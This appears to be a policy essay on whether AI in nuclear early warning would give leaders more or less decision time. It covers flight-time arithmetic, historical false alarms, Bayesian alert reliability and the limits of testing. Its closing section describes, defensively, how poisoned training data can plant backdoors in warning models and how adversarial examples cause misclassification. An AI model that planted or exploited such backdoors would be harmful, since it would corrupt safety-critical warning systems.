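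Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment, so a conventional attack can unintentionally raise the question of nuclear use. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for both kinds of attack. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a second SIPRI study, reports that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites and strategic bombers, both part of Russia's nuclear system, in 2024 and 2025. A warning team that loses its radar can no longer use it to check satellite warnings. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of November 2024 widened its stated conditions for nuclear use and explicitly counts drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead to it, though Russia has not used nuclear weapons.

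A case from South Asia is more dramatic but shows less about AI. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one strike targeted an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues describe the missile's guidance as AI-based and think the episode gives Pakistan a strong reason to speed up its own response with AI. But the time was short because the missile was fast and the distance was small. Guidance software mostly affects where a missile lands, so Pakistan would have had about as little time against a BrahMos without AI.

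### The rival's response

So far the other side has done nothing about the new software. Suppose instead that a rival moves its missiles closer, or fires them on a lower and quicker path, and the flight time falls from 30 minutes to 25. Even with assessment down to two minutes, the president has

25 − (2 + 2 + 8 + 10) = 3 minutes.

That is half of what the president had before AI. But without the software, the shorter flight would leave

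25 − (2 + 4 + 8 + 10) = 1 minute.

The software still saves two minutes. Whether AI has left the president worse off depends on why the flight time fell. If the rival would have deployed the faster weapons anyway, AI has recovered two of the five minutes lost. If the rival deployed them because of AI, then AI has left the president with three fewer minutes. The timetable is the same in both cases, so only evidence about the rival's motives can show which one applies.

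No one has shown that a country shortened its missiles' flight time because an opponent had improved its warning software, and it is not obvious why one would. A country that only wants to be able to retaliate loses nothing when Washington assesses warnings faster, but one that planned to destroy American silos before the missiles left them would want to offset the minutes Washington had gained.

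AI that helps to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces gives the rival a much better reason to react. Horowitz and colleagues write that a state that feared a disarming attack might automate more of its launch process, put its forces on higher alert, give field commanders authority to launch, or plan to strike first. Su and colleagues add that it might adopt launch on warning. They note American claims that China may be doing so, and quote a retired Chinese rocket-force officer who says that China can retaliate before an enemy's weapons land. But they write that AI has not yet been directly associated with the early-warning improvements that launch on warning needs. Nuclear states are moving in the direction critics fear, but nobody has shown that AI is the reason.

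These responses also affect decision time in different ways. Higher alert shortens the last step before launch, so it gives the rival's leaders more time to decide. But their mistakes would take effect sooner, and outsiders might misread the preparations. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a country getting ready to launch under attack can look just like one getting ready to attack.

Delegated authority can also give leaders more time. The Soviet Union reportedly built a system called Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the general staff was lost. Former Soviet officers said it was meant to relieve leaders of the pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning, since retaliation would follow even if those leaders were killed. But it also meant that a few relatively junior officers could start a nuclear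 war after a malfunction.

A rival might even respond in a way that calms both sides, such as by making its missiles mobile. A president does not need to launch a missile within minutes if the enemy cannot find it. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Su and colleagues cite, argued for mobile American ICBMs on the grounds that AI and better sensors might expose the country's submarines.

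Horowitz, writing alone in 2026, gives a general reason to doubt the worst predictions. Leaders want to control escalation themselves and usually avoid limiting their own options, so they have good reason to resist automatic or delegated launch. He expects that the states least confident that their forces would survive a first strike will take the greatest risks with AI, but says there is not yet enough evidence to test any of these claims.

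Horowitz and colleagues make a related point in a footnote to the 2019 paper: automation that provides more time when one side uses it may do harm when both sides do. Automated financial markets provide a precedent. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another's sales helped to drive American share prices down by about 9 percent, and most of the way back up, within roughly half an hour, though nobody had decided to cause a crash. During the fall, an automatic brake stopped trading in one heavily sold futures contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Because those programs placed their own orders, the comparison fits autonomous drones or cyber weapons much better than software that informs a president.

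### More alarms

Whoever sets up a detection system has to choose how strong a signal must be to trigger an alert. A lower threshold detects missiles that give off fainter signals, but it also produces more false alarms. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worry most about false alarms, while Chinese officials, who fear a surprise attack that would disarm them, worry more about missing a real attack. A country that is sure it could retaliate after being attacked can accept a higher threshold.

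More alerts can use up the time that faster assessment saves. Suppose a team handles ten alerts a day at four minutes each, for a total of 40 minutes. New software halves the time per alert, but the command also sets it to be more sensitive, and it produces thirty alerts a day. The team now spends 60 minutes on them. These numbers are invented because no government publishes real ones.

Most of those alerts would never reach the president. They would reduce decision time in a real attack only if the true warning arrived while the team was busy with a false one, or if months of false alarms had made commanders slower to believe it. Both are conjecture, and advocates want to use similar software to discard false tracks before anyone has to look at them. A better detector can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, unless the command uses all of the improvement to detect fainter signals.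 In 2024 Scharre and Depp raised one possible safeguard, a pair of AI systems with different algorithms and training data, so that a fault in one would not go unchecked. That should stop some false alarms, but the team would need time to resolve any disagreement between the two systems.

### Reserving the time for deliberation

Advocates can answer part of this argument well, because commanders write the procedures and can reserve the saved minutes for the president. In the example, the president's time ends at minute 20 with or without the software. A rule could forbid anyone on the call from pressing for a decision before minute 20, or from recommending a launch before the radars have reported. Staff could follow such a rule because it refers to a clock or an event they can see. Nobody on the call would know which minutes the software had saved, so staff could not follow an instruction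 to "use the saved time for deliberation".

Such a rule would stop staff from using the minutes for something else and would slow a hasty answer. It could not prevent shorter flight times or a faster conventional war. The five-second pause of 2010 worked because the exchange could impose it on every trader at once, but a nuclear command can impose a pause only on its own people.

The rule might not hold even there, because an American president has sole authority over launch and could ignore it. SIPRI suggests several layers of human authorisation, which would make a hasty order harder to give. But each additional person has to join the call, and getting people onto the line already takes most of the eight minutes allowed for the briefing. If finding a second official took two minutes, the safeguard would use up all the time the software had saved.

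Staff who had rehearsed the pause, including when the software was down, would be more likely to keep to it than staff who first used it under attack. The commander would also have to treat an early request for a decision as a mistake, even when the exercise ended well.

Whether a president followed the rule would depend mostly on what they expected to lose by waiting. A president who believes that the silos and the command system are about to be destroyed will treat it as an obstacle. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term and smaller ones to become more vulnerable. The United States could therefore keep such a rule, although a president will always be tempted to break it because the country has the option to launch on warning. Pakistan would find the rule much harder to keep because it has a smaller force and an adversary next door.

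## Why the promise of time drives adoption, and other ways to gain it

Nobody has yet shown whether AI would leave leaders with more time or less. Governments still have to decide whether to use it, and they can only act on what their officials believe about its effect on decision time.

Two extra minutes look very valuable to someone who thinks a president has six, even if the software saves them only on some days. According to Hays, clearer and more certain warning data would let leaders use that time for longer conferences with more decision-makers on the line. The same two minutes would matter little to a president who had six hours. The case for AI in warning is therefore strongest where the deadline is shortest, and most of it would disappear if a government removed the deadline.

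Officials have other motives too. The European Leadership Network (2025), a security think tank, mentions ageing nuclear infrastructure, the hope of benefiting from new technology and the wish not to fall behind adversaries. On ChinaTalk, Vaddi also cites money. The United States may have to deter two adversaries at once and can't quickly double its arsenal, so planners want to achieve more with fewer weapons. If they are unsure whether a warhead has destroyed a mobile launcher in a forest, they might need two or three. Better information, or a conventional weapon already circling nearby, could free those warheads for other uses. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which would be a reason to automate even if automation gave nobody more time to think.

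Adopting AI to gain time can also strengthen the case for adopting more of it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will shorten decisions until people have to rely on it to keep up. If AI-assisted targeting speeds up a conventional war, that speed becomes a reason to put AI into nuclear warning as well.

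### Fear of a faster rival

Saltini (2023), in *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, warns that the hope of a strategic edge and the fear of falling behind might together push the five recognised nuclear-weapon states into a race. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025), Sylvia Mishra calls this danger a "race to the bottom" and finds it especially alarming because states know so little about how their adversaries are using AI. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* criticises US policy for focusing on winning an AI race without addressing what that means for nuclear command.

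A state has no obvious reason to race here. The decision-time identity does not include the time Chinese officers take to assess a warning. If the American steps take 24 minutes, the president has six minutes left whether Chinese officers need four minutes for their own assessment or one. A warning centre loses nothing by being slower than a rival's, unlike a drone, which may lose a fight to a faster one.

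A rival's AI could still be dangerous. If the rival connected its sensors directly to its launchers, a false alarm could start an accidental war. If it used AI to find submarines and mobile missiles, it might be more tempted to strike first. But faster American assessment would not fix a faulty Russian sensor or hide an American submarine. Participants in the 2025 Federation of American Scientists (FAS) workshop asked whether China's use of AI in its nuclear systems should much affect the American analysis. The workshop report leaves the question open, but China's use of AI should probably have little effect on the analysis of American warning software.

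A state may follow its rival anyway, even without proof that the rival has adopted AI. According to the FAS report, China and the United States each assume that the other is pursuing nuclear uses of AI, and participants feared that states would assume the worst, that an adversary had connected its early-warning system to automated launches. Such a belief is hard to disprove because satellites can photograph silos but not the code running in a command centre. Suppose American planners guess that China has automated its warning system and start a programme of their own. Chinese intelligence finds out, and China starts one in response. The American planners then have real evidence of a Chinese programme that their own guess helped to create.

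The best-known case of nuclear automation did not set off such a race. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department and on AI at the White House, told ChinaTalk that only Russia has an automated decision system, Perimeter, and that it did not adopt the system out of fear of a "dead hand gap". In his view, Russia has it because its leaders don't trust their own people to carry out a launch order, while American leaders are confident that theirs would. The United States has not copied Perimeter, though a few analysts have urged it to. This suggests that a state's trust in its own officers can matter more than what its rival has built, but it is only one case, and a government would accept copying a decision aid much more easily than copying Perimeter.

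### What slows adoption

Much of the American system is too old to run AI in operations, according to the FAS report. Hays adds that several organisations share responsibility for buying the replacements. Age will matter less as the modernisation programme replaces the equipment, so FAS sees a short period for officials to decide where AI belongs before the new designs are fixed.

Nuclear culture is also cautious. Workshop participants with government experience said that people are unwilling to take risks with NC3. Some expected older leaders to distrust AI, while others thought leaders often accept it more readily than the people below them. McGuire remembers suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States should rule out AI for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Defence officials found the idea strange and wondered why anyone would want to use AI that way.

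Doubts about reliability have had a similar effect. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise run as part of a project for the State Department. The players had more confidence in advice from humans than from machines, and policymakers did not know the technology well enough to say how they would evaluate it. The researchers expected some of this distrust to fade with familiarity, and some may have faded already, since the study came out just as chatbots were becoming popular.

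Adoption also depends on money. Participants at the FAS workshop said that military technology start-ups had high market values but few products, and that without clear funding from Congress those products were unlikely to reach the nuclear system. Even a funded product takes time to change how a military works. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the speed of AI research matters less for nuclear risk than how fast armed forces can absorb it, which is slow.

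These restraints work best against a deliberate decision to put AI into the nuclear system. They do less to stop AI's influence from outside that system, which is still the larger worry for Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*. FAS also points out that as ordinary computing comes to depend on AI, the technology may become part of core NC3 systems by default. A routine software update could then add AI that a cautious committee would have rejected.

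### China, Russia, Britain and France

The public evidence is fullest for China, but it does not cover the warning centre. Yuan (2026) reports that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has made 2035 a milestone for modernising its forces and treats "intelligentisation", the Chinese term for building AI into them, as one of the pillars of that effort. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to see what AI it wants for command, surveillance and targeting. The requests do not establish that the PLA has these systems, and any use in nuclear command is an inference. SIPRI (2026), in a survey of China, India and the United States, concludes that AI enhances China's command and surveillance functions. It relied heavily on technical journals, media and industry reports because official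 policy is unclear.

The argument that China will use AI for nuclear warning rests mainly on China's incentives. Analysts at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, write that China is building early-warning capabilities that move it towards launch on warning, and that this gives Beijing more reason to have AI process the data. A force that plans to retaliate after an attack does not need to assess a warning within minutes. If the analysts are right, China is coming under the time pressure that makes AI attractive.

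The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* adds that the PLA's emphasis on reacting faster and merging sensor data weakens dual phenomenology, the check that requires two independent kinds of sensor. Merging the data need not weaken this check if officers can still see each sensor's reading. But if software combines an infrared reading and a radar reading into a single alert, officers may mistake the software's judgement for independent confirmation by two sensors.

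Chinese experts disagree about AI in NC3. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies described several ways it would raise the risk of nuclear escalation. The FAS report divides Chinese views into concerned, optimistic, risk-accepting and risk-resistant camps. It also notes that Xi Jinping, who has concentrated power in his own hands, would have to trust the machine's judgement.

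Russia has an old automated system, Perimeter, but there is very little public information about newer ones. Perimeter shows that Moscow has been willing to automate part of a launch procedure, but not that modern AI sorts Russian warning data today. The European Leadership Network includes Russia among the five states considering AI for functions that might directly or indirectly affect nuclear decisions, but it describes specific uses only as "probably being considered".

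The same "probably" applies to Britain and France. Saltini found that both stress that people must intervene in nuclear decisions. Gaining time should also matter less to them, because Britain keeps all its own nuclear weapons on submarines, France relies on submarines and aircraft, and neither has missiles in silos that it must launch before an attack destroys them. If they put AI into nuclear warning, the likelier reasons are ageing equipment and the wish to keep up with allies and adversaries. This is an inference from their forces, since neither government has published its reasoning in detail.

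### What AI should have to beat

AI is only one way to give leaders more time to decide. Before officials adopt it, FAS recommends that they check whether changes in doctrine, a reorganisation or simpler technical upgrades would bring similar benefits at lower risk. In 2025 FAS knew of no American guidance or metrics for making this comparison.

There are good reasons for the recommendation. Most AI proposals shorten one step by a minute or two, and the president loses that time if another step takes longer. Some of the alternatives remove the deadline altogether, so slow staff or software matter much less, and these alternatives still work when the software is wrong.

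FAS does not make the comparison or give any times or costs. The times below come from the running example, in which the president has six minutes. The costs are rough judgements because nobody has published comparable prices.

| Change | Time gained | Cost | Can one state do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that halves assessment | 2 minutes | Unknown, including testing and training | Yes |
| Dropping launch on warning | Hours or more | Little new equipment, but possible loss of the silo missiles | Yes |
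| Lowering alert levels | Hours, but only if launch on warning goes too | Storage, crews and inspections | Yes, at some risk |
| Survivable forces and command posts | Hours or more | Probably billions of dollars | Yes |
| Better crisis communication | None in a real surprise attack; perhaps hours or days in a slower crisis | Probably small | No |
| Faster conference links | 4 minutes if they halve the briefing term | Probably modest | Yes |
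| Better sensors | A minute or two, or more against missiles that sensors now miss | Probably billions of dollars | Yes |

**Dropping launch on warning** gains so much time because leaders can then wait to decide until they know what has happened. It helps most against a submarine near the coast, where the running example gave a decision time of minus nine minutes.

Critics of giving up launch on warning reply that an enemy might be more willing to attack the silo missiles if it knew they would not be launched on warning. The United States keeps its intentions vague for this reason. Hays calls the policy "calculated ambiguity" and writes that American plans contain elements of launching on warning, launching after the first detonations and riding out the attack. A government could keep some of the ambiguity by dropping launch on warning from its plans and exercises without announcing it.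 This would still give the president more time to decide, though it would not reassure a rival. An enemy who destroyed every silo would still face the submarines, so the objection is strongest if the submarines or the links to them might not survive.

**Lowering alert levels** means making missiles slower to launch, for instance by storing the warheads separately. Done halfway, it makes things worse. If orders and launch took 20 minutes instead of 10, the president would have

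30 − (2 + 4 + 8 + 20) = −4 minutes.

If launches took several hours, launching on warning would be impossible, so leaders would have no reason to rush. They would also have hours to cancel a mistaken order. In a crisis, however, if one side started putting its warheads back on its missiles, the other would notice and do the same, and whichever finished first would have a temporary advantage. Each government would therefore want the other to remove its warheads too, and want inspectors to confirm it.

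**Survivable forces and command posts** allow a president to wait without giving up the ability to retaliate. The United States already has some of what it needs, including E-4B aircraft that can serve as flying command centres and E-6B aircraft that can pass orders to submerged submarines by very-low-frequency radio. Britain has a much cheaper supplement, the "letters of last resort" in which each prime minister tells the captains of the missile submarines what to do if all communications are lost. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. The letters take pressure off the prime minister, much as Perimeter was meant to do for Soviet leaders, but the prime minister makes the choice in advance, with plenty of time to think.

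Deterrence is less of a problem here, because forces that can survive an attack deter better than forces that can't. The larger problem is that AI might help an enemy find the survivable forces. On ChinaTalk, McGuire doubted that the United States could count on hiding submarines even for the next five to ten years, although he would still build the new Columbia class. Vaddi did not think the oceans would soon become transparent enough to expose submarines, but said that even a 10 percent increase in risk to them might change how the country deploys its nuclear forces. If McGuire is right, submarines will provide less time than the table suggests, despite the billions of dollars spent on them.

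**Better crisis communication** includes hotlines between leaders, one of the confidence-building measures that Wehsener and colleagues propose. The Institute for Security and Technology is also working on CATALINK, which Cortino (2026), in *IST at STRATCOM*, describes as a project to build a "resilient global communications system" that would prevent conflicts from starting or escalating. The page gives no cost or estimate of time gained.

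A call to Moscow would itself use up some of the president's six minutes, and the answer might not help, because a government that had launched a surprise attack might well deny it, just as an innocent one would. A secure line is more useful when both sides want to prevent escalation, such as after an accidental launch or during a regional war that neither wants to become nuclear. The line should at least not weaken deterrence, provided that a president doesn't treat a denial as proof.

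**Conventional upgrades** are the dullest option and compare surprisingly well. Getting people onto the line takes most of the eight minutes allowed for the briefing. If better conference links and more practice cut the eight to four, the president would have

30 − (2 + 4 + 4 + 10) = 10 minutes.

That would gain twice as much time as halving the assessment, and nobody would have to trust a new kind of software. It is hard to think of an objection based on deterrence.

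New satellites and radars would usually add less time. They would help more if they caught a missile that today's sensors miss, or if a second type of sensor confirmed an attack before the ground radars could. Hays notes that Russia and China are fielding weapons that threaten satellites, so a warning system that relies more on space could be easier to blind. Analysts might also need AI to cope with the extra data.

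### Whether the alternatives need a rival's help

Supporters of AI can reply that some of the alternatives need a rival's cooperation and others weaken deterrence, while a state can adopt AI alone. Cooperation does look unlikely at present. Perry World House notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence instead. France, for example, announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal.

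The reply works well against crisis communication, which needs the other side to answer, and against lowering alert levels, which is much safer if both sides do it. The worry about deterrence applies to dropping launch on warning. But a state can adopt survivable command posts, conference links and better sensors without anyone else's agreement, and they don't make retaliation less likely. AI would have to cost less, be delivered sooner or gain more minutes than these measures, and its supporters have not yet published figures for any of the three.

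If a state adopts AI unilaterally, other governments will see that a programme exists but not what it does, and may assume the worst. Perry World House is more hopeful about agreements on AI than about those in most other parts of arms control, partly because commercial testing practices for AI are already public and governments could refer to them without revealing secret programmes. A state that adopted AI unilaterally might therefore still want its rival's cooperation.

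A government can choose more than one item from the table. Warning software would be safer in a country that had already dropped launch on warning, because people would have time to check it, but they would also need it less.

A fair comparison would test every option in the same scenarios, including a false alarm and a failure of the new equipment. It would count both the total minutes available to the president and the minutes the president had with confirmed information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants governments to hold independent "fail-safe reviews", which periodically check nuclear systems for ways a weapon could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. It wants future reviews to cover AI. A review team with access to classified timings could make the comparison far better than outsiders can.

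### Accepted and contested uses

Despite this dispute, analysts agree about many uses of AI. Participants in the FAS workshop saw little risk in using it for logistics, maintenance and the management of forces, and thought it could make the weapons safer. The report also describes training, simulations and war games as well suited to AI, including language models, although it warns that the risks there are not well understood. In general, participants worried less about outputs that people could check without time pressure. If AI wrongly predicts that a pump will fail, for example, a technician loses an afternoon.

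They placed planning, targeting and decision support at the risky end, along with attempts to predict an adversary's behaviour. Early warning is harder to place. The FAS report lists it among the low-stakes uses, but the term there covers older, rule-based programs that combine several streams of data. Mishra names strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting (changing targets as new intelligence arrives) as the three areas where AI use and risk are likely to be greatest. McGuire told ChinaTalk that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" and would be hugely beneficial for early warning, as long as the president alone decides whether to use a nuclear weapon.

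The accepted uses of AI, in maintenance and training, would add hardly anything to the president's six minutes because that work happens long before a warning arrives. The uses that might add minutes are contested.

One of the most contested ways to gain time is to act before a missile is launched. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US military is increasingly building AI into systems for "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict a launch and stop it through sabotage, cyberattack or an air strike. A correct prediction could give a president hours instead of minutes to decide. But if the president acted on a wrong prediction, the United States would attack another country's nuclear forces when no launch was coming.

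## Whether an AI-assisted warning can be trusted

Extra decision time helps a president only if the warning is probably true. All the evidence on how reliable such warnings are comes from false alarms. The best-documented ones, in 1979, 1980 and 1983, had different causes, and it is far from clear that AI would have prevented them.

### What went wrong in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that test data imitating an attack had got into the live warning computers. Nobody fully worked out how, and NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

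Officers caught the error by going behind the display. As PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes, they looked at the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations, and neither showed an attack. It took eight minutes from the appearance of the test data until NORAD was confident that there was no attack, by the count in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The alarm also sent ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft into the air, the latter without the president. If staff in the running example needed eight minutes for their assessment instead of four, the president would have

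30 − (2 + 8 + 8 + 10) = 2 minutes.

AI that classified the incoming data might not have helped, because the test data imitated a Soviet attack and a model trained to recognise one would probably have raised the alarm too. A program that compared the display with the raw sensor readings would have exposed the error, but such a program doesn't need machine learning.

The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:25 in the morning, when a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. The arms control analyst Pavel Podvig used declassified documents to reconstruct the night on his research site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. A minute later NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. The displays continued to show attacks, including 2,020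 ICBMs on a display at SAC and 200 submarine-launched missiles on one in the Pentagon war room. The last conference call ended 32 minutes after the first reading.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) attributes the false alert to a faulty chip. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. Staff realised within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern and different posts were seeing different attacks. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the error came back. A declassified memo at the National Security Archive records that NORAD immediately had no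 confidence in the displays, but SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again and took 17 minutes to end the alert.

Better analysis of the sensor data would have made no difference in 1980, because the fault came after the analysis. Podvig asks what would have happened if the display had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI system instead of numbers. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the software had produced the assessment. A language model might also have hidden the best clue, the stray 2s in a row of digits, by turning them into a fluent sentence about a large submarine-launched attack.

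Officials disagreed about how dangerous these alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, while the GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, since starting bomber engines is a much less drastic step than launching missiles. The date of the best-known story about these alarms is uncertain. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 2,200 incoming missiles, and called back to correct the report a minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the president. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of the June alarm.

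On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new Oko satellite warning system falsely reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that high clouds over a missile field in Montana reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensor. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep sunlight out, but near the equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up in a way that let it in.

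Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alarm as false, reasoning that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, the console gave the warning its highest reliability rating. This made Petrov more suspicious because he didn't think the system could be that reliable in those conditions. He later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. Chatham House estimates that there were eight to fifteen minutes for checks but doesn't estimate how many he used.

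Podvig, in an earlier article on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), praises Petrov's judgement but disputes the common claim that he saved the world. He argues that the computer sent the alarm up the chain automatically, that at least three levels of command stood above Petrov's, and that Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory before launching. This is persuasive, although it assumes that frightened leaders would have kept to the plan.

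Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, argues that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed protocol. A modern model might do better if its training data included sunlight reflections like those that caused the 1983 false alarm. Forden and colleagues report that the Russians went on to collect more than fifteen years of data on natural phenomena, but in 1983 the system was new and those data did not exist. A model using a new kind of sensor today would also lack such data.

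### What one alert is worth

Petrov's 50/50 was a guess. Working out what the figure should be takes three numbers: how common attacks are, how often the system detects one, and how often it raises an alarm when there is none. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack in a given alert period, meaning a stretch of time in which the system is watching, is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99.9 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 quiet periods. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alert means an attack is

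(0.999 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percent. That seems far too low for such a good detector, but counting cases shows why it is right. Ten million periods would contain about 100 attacks, nearly all of them detected, and about 1,000 false alarms. Only 100 of the 1,100 alerts would be real.

A second sensor of the same quality makes a warning far more reliable if its errors are independent of the first one's. It would repeat only 1 in 10,000 of the 1,000 false alarms, leaving an average of 0.1 false alarms against almost 100 real attacks. When both sensors give an alert, the chance of an attack is therefore about 99.9 percent. If the second sensor always makes the same mistakes as the first, it adds nothing. Otherwise, the chance depends on how many false alarms have a cause that triggers both sensors.

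| Second sensor | False alarms left, per 100 attacks | Chance that the alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| Shares every error | 1,000 | 9% |
| Shares 1 false alarm in 10 | 100 | 50% |
| Shares 1 false alarm in 100 | 10 | 91% |
| Independent | 0.1 | 99.9% |

According to Chatham House, Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites and they matched the warning. If so, the match was weak confirmation, because satellites of the same design were built to detect the same kind of light. The Soviet Union apparently responded the next year by dedicating a backup satellite with a very different viewing angle, so that at least one satellite would always be free of reflections.

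AI could weaken dual phenomenology, the American rule that two different types of sensor must confirm an attack, even if the sensors themselves don't change. If one model processes both the infrared and the radar data, or if two models were trained on the same faulty simulation, a single software error could produce both alerts.

The calculation also affects how useful the minutes that AI might save would be. If faster assessment gained two minutes, they would mostly come before the radars report, when the probability that an attack is real is 9 percent rather than 99.9 percent.

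Whether a 9 percent chance of a real attack is enough to act on depends on the action. It is enough for starting bomber engines, because crews can switch them off again. According to a 1980 Pentagon memo at the National Security Archive, the bomber force had to go on higher alert at any sign of missiles, however unlikely. A president who launched missiles on the same evidence would be responding to a false alarm ten times out of eleven.

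All three inputs are invented, and nobody can measure how likely an attack is. A severe crisis might raise the chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the same alert from the same sensor would then mean a 91 percent chance of attack. Officers adjust for this informally. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* suggests that officers in 1979 doubted the warning from the start partly because tensions were low.

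In practice, people already screened sensor data heavily before involving senior officers. From January 1979 to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,850 conference calls to look at sensor data, of which 147 dealt with possible threats to North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers, and none was an attack. If attacks came once in 100,000 days, the chance that a given threat assessment conference was responding to a real attack would have been about 1 in 700.

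One of those four events involved real missiles. A Soviet submarine exercise in March 1980 included a launch whose path at first seemed to point towards the United States. Even a perfect launch detector would have reported it. Agahi points out that judging whether a launch is a threat takes political and military context that an AI system may lack.

### Testing for an attack that has never happened

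AI might bring the false-alarm rate well below 1 in 10,000, but proving it is difficult. If software fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So after n trials with no failures, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is known as the "rule of three".

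Showing that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. At one trial a day, 30,000 trials would take 82 years, and at one an hour they would take almost three and a half years. After a substantial change to the software, the developers would have to start again unless they could show that the old results still applied.

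False alarms are easier to measure than missed attacks. A command can run new software on live data, with nobody acting on the output, and count its false alarms. Showing that the software detects 99.9 percent of attacks would take about 3,000 attacks without a miss, and there have been no real ones. Showing that two sensors have a joint false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 million would take 300 million clean trials, which is too many to be practical. Anyone who relies on that figure is therefore relying on an engineering argument that the sensors fail independently.

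The trials must also represent the conditions in which people will use the software. The 1983 alarm depended on a particular alignment of sun, cloud and satellite near the equinox, so thirty thousand trials between June and August would have missed it. Peacetime data have a similar weakness, because a war could bring jamming, damaged radars and large numbers of conventional missiles.

Some data do exist. In 1980, American satellites already compared each new infrared signal with signals from earlier Soviet launches, and missile tests have added to such records since. But the data include no nuclear attack and few nuclear crises. Su and colleagues describe this gap as a common concern about training AI for decision support.

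Developers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, but a simulation contains only what its developers thought of. Oko's designers believed the satellites' viewing angle kept sunlight out. If they had written a simulator, they would probably have built the same assumption into it, and software trained and tested on that simulator would have passed every test and then failed in the same way. A model can also learn quirks of the simulator. If simulated missiles always leave slightly cleaner tracks than real ones, the model may learn to rely on clean tracks.

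The Federation of American Scientists memo on risk assessment recommends testing on data relevant to the actual deployment, and notes that such data could be highly sensitive. Secrecy would then limit how many outsiders could check the result.

### Deliberate deception

The failures described so far were accidental, but an enemy would look for inputs that make the software fail and use them deliberately. The Federation's memo lists several methods of attack. Someone who poisons the training data or tampers with the code can plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the model misbehave when its input contains a chosen pattern. Adversarial examples are inputs altered, often very slightly, so that a finished model misclassifies them. Su and colleagues warn that because these systems are so opaque, corrupted training data could lead to dangerous decisions.

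The rule of three does not protect against backdoors. A backdoor that responds to one pattern in a billion would almost certainly go undetected in 30,000 random trials, yet it would work every time the enemy used that pattern. Testers have to search for backdoors deliberately, and finding none is much weaker evidence that none exist than a clean run of random trials is that ordinary errors are rare.

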